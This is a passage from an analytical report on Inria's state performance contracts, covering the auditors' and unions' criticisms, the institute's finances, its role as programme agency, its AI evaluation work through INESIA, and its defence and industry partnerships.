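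Inria led the first AI research plan alone. The plan was succeeded by a *programme et équipements prioritaires de recherche* (PEPR), one of the large research programmes of the France 2030 investment plan, led jointly by Inria, the CNRS and the CEA. According to a footnote in the Hcéres report, the auditors concluded that the governance had to change accordingly and that partner universities should have more say.

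The committee attached this footnote to its own praise, based on interviews, for Inria's ability to unite researchers around a national programme. The two judgements are compatible, since Inria could have run the first plan well and still given universities too small a role. Joint leadership also reduces Inria's conflict of interest over calls for projects but does not remove it, because the other two bodies have teams that could benefit too.

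### Objections inside Inria

Some of Inria's staff had reservations about the contract or distrusted it. Hcéres listed this among the institute's weaknesses and attributed it to the contract's general direction, the emphasis on public policy and digital sovereignty, and the reorganisation. The committee had met staff representatives, but it did not set out their arguments or estimate how many people shared them.

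An earlier reorganisation may have contributed. Inria had planned to cut its support staff by 11% between 2013 and 2020 under a project called Opt'in, and 103 engineers and technicians left voluntarily from 2016 to 2018. Management abandoned the approach in 2018 and later hired 113 people, but the contract Inria signed acknowledged that the project had caused real social unease and more stress at work.

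Management admitted to the committee that the new strategy had met with misunderstanding, opposition and sometimes strong resistance. The committee thought that the pandemic and the wider social climate had made this worse. It also found that Inria had done too little to explain the changes, and had made so many so quickly that there was no time to consolidate them.

Inria's own evaluation committee objected in 2020 to the use of publication counts and conference rankings. Inria moved towards the committee's position on evaluating project teams. Under a new process introduced in 2021, it tells reviewers not to rely on quantitative indicators, and three-quarters of the reviewers have come from abroad. But in its self-evaluation Inria still used the CORE conference ranking that the committee had criticised, reporting that more than a quarter of its conference papers were in the top two categories.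 Hcéres partly supported both sides, asking for a more qualitative approach and for more international comparisons.

The promised reform of promotions showed fewer signs of progress. Inria's self-evaluation contained very little on what had changed. The experts considered this reform indispensable to the whole strategy.

Management had often presented the strategy to the board. Hcéres wanted management to also fully involve the scientific council, the evaluation committee and the staff consultation body in monitoring the contract and deciding what to adjust. Management replied that it would involve more of Inria's staff in preparing the next contract and setting the pace of change.

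## What does the 2024–2028 contract change, and how has it fared so far?

Inria's board adopted the 2024–2028 contract in December 2024, nearly a year into its term. Neither the full text nor the date ministers signed it appears to be public. The CNRS published its contract for the same years, *Contrat d'objectifs, de moyens et de performance* (2025). Most of what outsiders know about Inria's contract comes from Inria's annual report, state auditors and two unions that criticised a 73-page draft in October 2024. The board may have changed that draft before adopting it.

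In Inria's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025), chief executive Bruno Sportisse presents the contract as a continuation of the previous one, built on the ten recommendations that Hcéres made in 2024. Inria now defines its main mission as contributing to the nation's digital sovereignty through research and innovation, and it is now to be both a research institute and a programme agency, which coordinates national research in its field.

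In *La présentation du COMP sans moyens au CA soulève énormément d'inquiétudes* (2024), the unions SNCS-FSU and SNTRS-CGT disputed the first change. Management had described the new mission as a return to Inria's origins. The unions replied by quoting Inria's 1967 founding law, which lists research, training and documentation but not sovereignty. Both sides have a point, since the law was part of the Plan Calcul, which the government launched to make France less dependent on others for computing.

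Only a few of the contract's targets are known, all from the draft:

- women should lead 40% of project teams, up from a target of 30% in the last contract;
- Inria should meet the legal quota for employees with disabilities by 2027. The quota is 6%, which Inria had already promised to reach by 2023;
- half of the project teams created in 2028 should be "new", as a sign of scientific risk-taking. This presumably means teams that do not continue an earlier one.

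The draft also set deadlines, most of them in 2025, for scientific roadmaps. Under the draft, Inria would use bonuses to encourage scientists to work with selected companies, much as Hcéres had recommended in 2019. The unions saw this as a threat to academic freedom, because staff could not see the framework agreements Inria had signed with these companies.

Hcéres had also asked Inria to involve its staff in preparing the contract. Management held meetings in the centres and departments, but according to SNCS-FSU and SNTRS-CGT, it circulated no documents beforehand and refused to share its slides afterwards. Management marked the draft confidential and released it to staff only after the board had discussed it on 17 October, which left staff less than two months before the vote.

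### Money

In the draft contract, the unions found no sign of the multi-year funding commitment that Hcéres had wanted from the state. The adopted version probably doesn't include one either. In the annual report, Inria's head of administration, Benoît Laroche de Roussane, was asked whether the institute could afford its ambitions. He answered that the right order was to have a strategy first and then find ways to finance it. He said the contract had helped justify the 2025 budget, but mentioned no sum promised by the state.

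The accounts for 2024 are better than those for 2023, though still weak:

| € million | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| State subsidy | 191.6 | 204.7 |
| Total receipts | 268.3 | 323.2 |
| Spending | 289.5 | 312.8 |
| Cash balance | −21.2 | +10.4 |
| Accounting result | −35.6 | −26.7 |

Project money contributed a lot to the cash surplus. Inria raised €118.5 million beyond its subsidy in 2024, about €100 million of it from time-limited grants for particular projects and programmes. The payroll for posts under the state's staffing ceiling used about 88% of the subsidy, only slightly less than the share that had worried Hcéres. Inria's external auditors also kept two reservations about the accounts because problems with new accounting software prevented them from confirming some of the liabilities and assets.

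A promise of money might not have been worth much anyway. A French law sets yearly increases in research funding up to 2030, but in its opinion on the 2026 budget, the Sénat found that the government was falling even further short of that year's increase than of the previous year's. It also found that research bodies faced new social costs that the state covered only partly or not at all.

### The December 2023 decree

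Hcéres had asked the state to update the decree that defines Inria's missions, last amended in 2014. A few months before that request, the research ministry's *Décret no 2023-1321 du 27 décembre 2023* (2023) had gathered existing decrees into the regulatory part of the research code, with effect from 1 January 2024. It moved Inria's missions into the code but did not add the new role of programme agency.

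The gap matters more for Inria than for most of the other bodies that run agencies. *Les agences de programmes* (2025), a Cour des comptes inquiry requested by the Assemblée nationale's finance committee, compares their legal missions. Inserm and Inrae, the national institutes for medical and agricultural research, may already coordinate research in their fields. Inria has no such power, and its closest legal duty is to provide expertise and support for public policy. The Cour called this paradoxical, because Inria had been preparing to become an agency since 2021. The Cour recommended writing the agency role into the research bodies' statutes, partly to give the role legitimacy with their partners.

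The draft contract included a plan to amend the part of the code on Inria's organisation and operation. The unions objected that Hcéres had never asked for this, which was true in a narrow sense, since it had asked for new missions rather than a new organisation. The unions may also have been concerned about their own position, because the same part of the code gives staff four elected seats on the board. In September 2026 the union SNESUP (2026) was still complaining that the state had set up the agencies quietly, without changing any law or regulation.

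### The programme agency for digital science

The idea of programme agencies came from a June 2023 report to the research minister by Philippe Gillet, a university professor, which proposed giving research bodies an extra task without changing their own research. When President Macron announced seven agencies that December, he spoke instead of "transforming" the research bodies into agencies. The Cour des comptes found that the state had never decided which of the two it wanted. Inria's agency covers algorithms, software and their uses, while the CEA runs a separate one for components and digital infrastructure.

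Under the ministers' letters of July 2024, each agency proposes national research programmes, studies where its field is heading and brings researchers together. The state decides which programmes to fund, and the national research funding agency (ANR) manages the money. The seven agencies drew up 15 programmes between spring and autumn 2024. The state did not choose among them until July 2025, seven months later than planned.

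The agencies control little money directly. Inria's agency receives a running subsidy of just under €1 million a year. The state set aside €300 million from France 2030 for the first programmes of all seven agencies. According to the French government, one programme that Inria's agency leads, on reducing the environmental footprint of digital technology, has €25 million.

But Inria's agency has more influence than you would expect from its budget. The new programmes rely much less on open calls, and the agencies instead select many projects in advance. The auditors welcomed this because it saves paperwork. It also worsens the conflict of interest, since an agency that picks projects has more opportunity to favour its host than one that helps to draft an open call.

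Inria's agency is also by far the largest. The seven agencies planned to employ the equivalent of 75 full-time staff in 2025, more than two-thirds of them at Inria. At a November 2025 hearing (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 042*, 2025), Nacer Meddah of the Cour des comptes explained that Inria had put programmes it already ran under the agency's name. He also described Inria's approach as more directive than that of the CNRS or Inserm, which had stressed coordination.

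By mid-2025 Inria's agency had eleven programmes. Six cover fields of technology, including AI evaluation, cybersecurity and quantum computing, and three cover health, the environment and education. Another, Apollo, builds software for public authorities. Its pilot project, Catala, turns legal texts into reliable code, and Inria is testing it on income tax and benefit calculations with the tax and family-benefit authorities. The last, Programme Inria Quadrant, funds risky research at any French university or research body.

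The agency has little separation from Inria's own interests. It is a department of Inria with no legal existence of its own. Inria's chief executive chairs it and appoints its executive director, Sophie Proust, who is also part of Inria's senior management. The government did not ask the research bodies to build a "Chinese wall" between their agencies and the rest of their work.

The main safeguard is a committee of 19 partners, including the CNRS, the CEA, university associations and two industry committees. It met three times in 2024. When the auditors surveyed its members, 21% thought it did not meet often enough. A second committee, which links the agency to ministries, met once that year, and the real discussions took place elsewhere.

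The Cour des comptes contrasted this with the United States, where federal agencies mostly fund university laboratories and so have less reason to favour their own researchers. It wanted each French agency to have internal rules, a full-time director and a duty to inform its partners about some budget and staffing decisions, but it didn't propose copying the American system straight away. Meddah also suggested measuring how much of the programmes' money goes to bodies other than the host, which would be the most direct test of whether Inria favours its own teams.

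Inria's unions have the opposite worry, that the agency will absorb the institute's money. In their *Contribution to the Scientific part of the COMP* (2024), their elected representatives on Inria's scientific board asked management to separate the two budgets. They also noted that the draft highlighted only scientific topics that the agency covered, and proposed a target for the share of project teams working on other subjects. Separate budgets would help with both worries, since outsiders could then check whether money was flowing from the agency to the institute or the other way round.

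### AI and its evaluation

Inria's largest AI task is still coordinating the research part of the national AI strategy, which it has done since 2018, although the job now includes higher education. The state has put €360 million into nine "AI clusters" for research and training, and Inria coordinates their work. Inria also runs AI Factory France with GENCI, the national supercomputing company. The project will build services for AI developers around a new supercomputer, Alice Recoque.

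The biggest change is in evaluation, which barely figured in the 2019–2023 contract. It is now one of the agency's main programmes, at least going by Inria's name for it. Université de Lorraine (2025) lists the same programme simply as "AI" in its framework agreement with Inria.

Inria is also one of four members of INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. The others are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the digital regulation centre PEReN and the national metrology laboratory, LNE. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers INESIA together with the economy ministry's business department. Its work has three parts:

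- analysing systemic risks that bear on national security;
- supporting AI regulation;
- evaluating how well AI models perform and how reliable they are.

According to Inria, INESIA is meant to give French market regulators tools and methods for applying the EU's AI Act, and to support the European AI Office. The first part of its work comes much closer to AI safety than anything in the 2019–2023 contract. But the annual report doesn't explain which risks INESIA studies, which models it tests or what it has found.

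INESIA came from a government decision, not from the contract. In June 2024, six months before the board adopted the contract, Inria signed an agreement with LNE to prepare for INESIA. Inria's centre of expertise on international AI cooperation grew out of the centre for the Global Partnership on AI promised under the previous contract. In December 2024 Inria announced a network linking it with similar centres in Montreal and Tokyo. The centres work with the OECD and draw on nearly 150 experts.

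Two more initiatives followed in October 2026: a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, and an agreement between Inria and Arcom, France's media regulator. Both fit the contract's emphasis on evaluation and public policy, but Inria's account of the contract in its 2024 annual report mentions neither, so it is unclear whether the contract called for them.

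The union representatives on the scientific board thought the draft's section on AI was too close to what industry wanted to hear. They wrote that it dwelt on AI's benefits and left out reproducibility, ethics and risks to society, where a public institute could contribute most. They asked a colleague in robotics to check the draft's statement that AI was profoundly transforming that field. He replied that AI had greatly improved machine vision but its contribution elsewhere was much less clear, and that it accounted for about 15% of the topics at the field's main conference.

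The union representatives' complaint about independence matters more for INESIA. An evaluator is useful only if it can publish findings that the government dislikes, and the representatives gave two examples from the last contract period to show that Inria discouraged this. In the first, specialists analysed the risks of Covid contact-tracing apps while Inria was leading development of the government's app, and management later presented their work to Hcéres as an "expression of opposition". In the second, a researcher modelled the effects of the 2020 pension reform. Inria refused him bonuses, and the head of human resources wrote that the work did not fit the contract's strategy. These accounts give only the representatives' side of the disputes. Still, the charter they proposed to protect Inria's experts would cost little and would suit an institute that now helps the state evaluate AI.

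### Defence and security

The previous contract had already made defence partnerships a priority. Since 2020, Inria's management has described closer ties with the armed forces ministry as its first priority in supporting public policy. The unions objected to the growing place of defence in the draft contract and to a plan to turn all of Inria into a restricted zone, where outsiders need security clearance to work in a laboratory.

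The biggest difference from 2019 is that more of the defence work now involves AI. Inria Défense et Sécurité, which Inria governs jointly with the ministry, produces labelled data for training and testing military AI systems, and works on AI for drones and robots. An Inria project team developed INDAGO, a program that analyses both the connections and the messages in a communication network, and several of the ministry's departments use it. Inria has also laid the basis for a partnership on detecting manipulated information with Viginum, the state service that monitors foreign digital interference.

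Inria also works with military intelligence and with companies such as Airbus and Safran. In a European project led by Dassault, it is responsible for the part on sovereignty in AI for aircraft software, and it has drawn up criteria with Dassault for judging that sovereignty. Inria reported doing most of this work in 2024, so the work grew out of the previous contract and the ministry's own needs, and the new contract continues it.

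### Start-ups and companies

The new contract seems to keep the same approach to technology transfer while giving industry more say. Inria told the Cour des comptes that the contract brings the industry committee for trusted software and digital services into the agency's governance. The auditors were not convinced that such arrangements were enough, and found that companies were mostly just consulted. Meddah, who called innovation a blind spot of the scheme, told deputies that the agencies could propose only projects between public bodies.

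Inria and its spin-off Probabl are turning research software for data and AI into products that companies can rely on. They began with Inria's best-known software, the AI toolkit scikit-learn. The work is part of P16, an initiative launched in September 2024 under the national AI strategy. The decision to launch P16 came before the contract.

The results are still hard to judge. Inria received €11 million from research contracts in 2024, but that figure includes public clients, so it is unclear how much came from companies. Patents and licences brought in €1 million. The annual report profiles several start-ups but doesn't give the number of projects Inria Startup Studio supported, so it is unclear whether Inria ever reached its target of 100 a year. One of the profiled start-ups, Pulse Audition, makes glasses that use AI to help people with hearing loss follow speech. In January 2025 the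 eyewear group EssilorLuxottica announced that it was buying the company.

In November 2026 Inria signed a five-year agreement with Atos, a French technology company. Inria has sought long-term partnerships of this kind with French industry since 2019, but the annual report's account of the 2024–2028 contract does not mention Atos.

### A proposal to move researchers to universities

Most published criticism of the contract has come from unions and auditors. No AI safety organisation appears to have assessed the contract. Members of parliament have focused on the agencies, especially their funding. At the November 2025 hearing, the deputy Mickaël Bouloux said that earlier research alliances had failed for lack of lasting support, and asked what would happen to the agencies after France 2030, which ends in 2027.

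In July 2026, the news outlet La Lettre reported that a confidential report by the Cour des comptes went further and proposed moving researchers from national bodies, including Inria, to universities. Neither the report nor any formal reply from Inria appears to be public.

In October 2021 the court had already suggested that the national bodies could become funding agencies and give up their regional sites. It returned to the idea in *Les agences de programmes*, where it explained that turning research bodies into true agencies would require the state to transfer their researchers, equipment and money to universities, merge two categories of civil servant and rewrite the bodies' statutes. The auditors thought this impossible in the 18 months the president had allowed, but they did not reject it as a long-term aim.

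Such a reform would end the double role at the centre of the new contract, because Inria would remain an agency but lose its project teams, as its unions had feared in 2024. Inria may also have made the change easier, since its centres already carry the names of their universities, which its researchers help to run. But the reform would also largely remove the agency's conflict of interest, because Inria would no longer have its own teams to favour.
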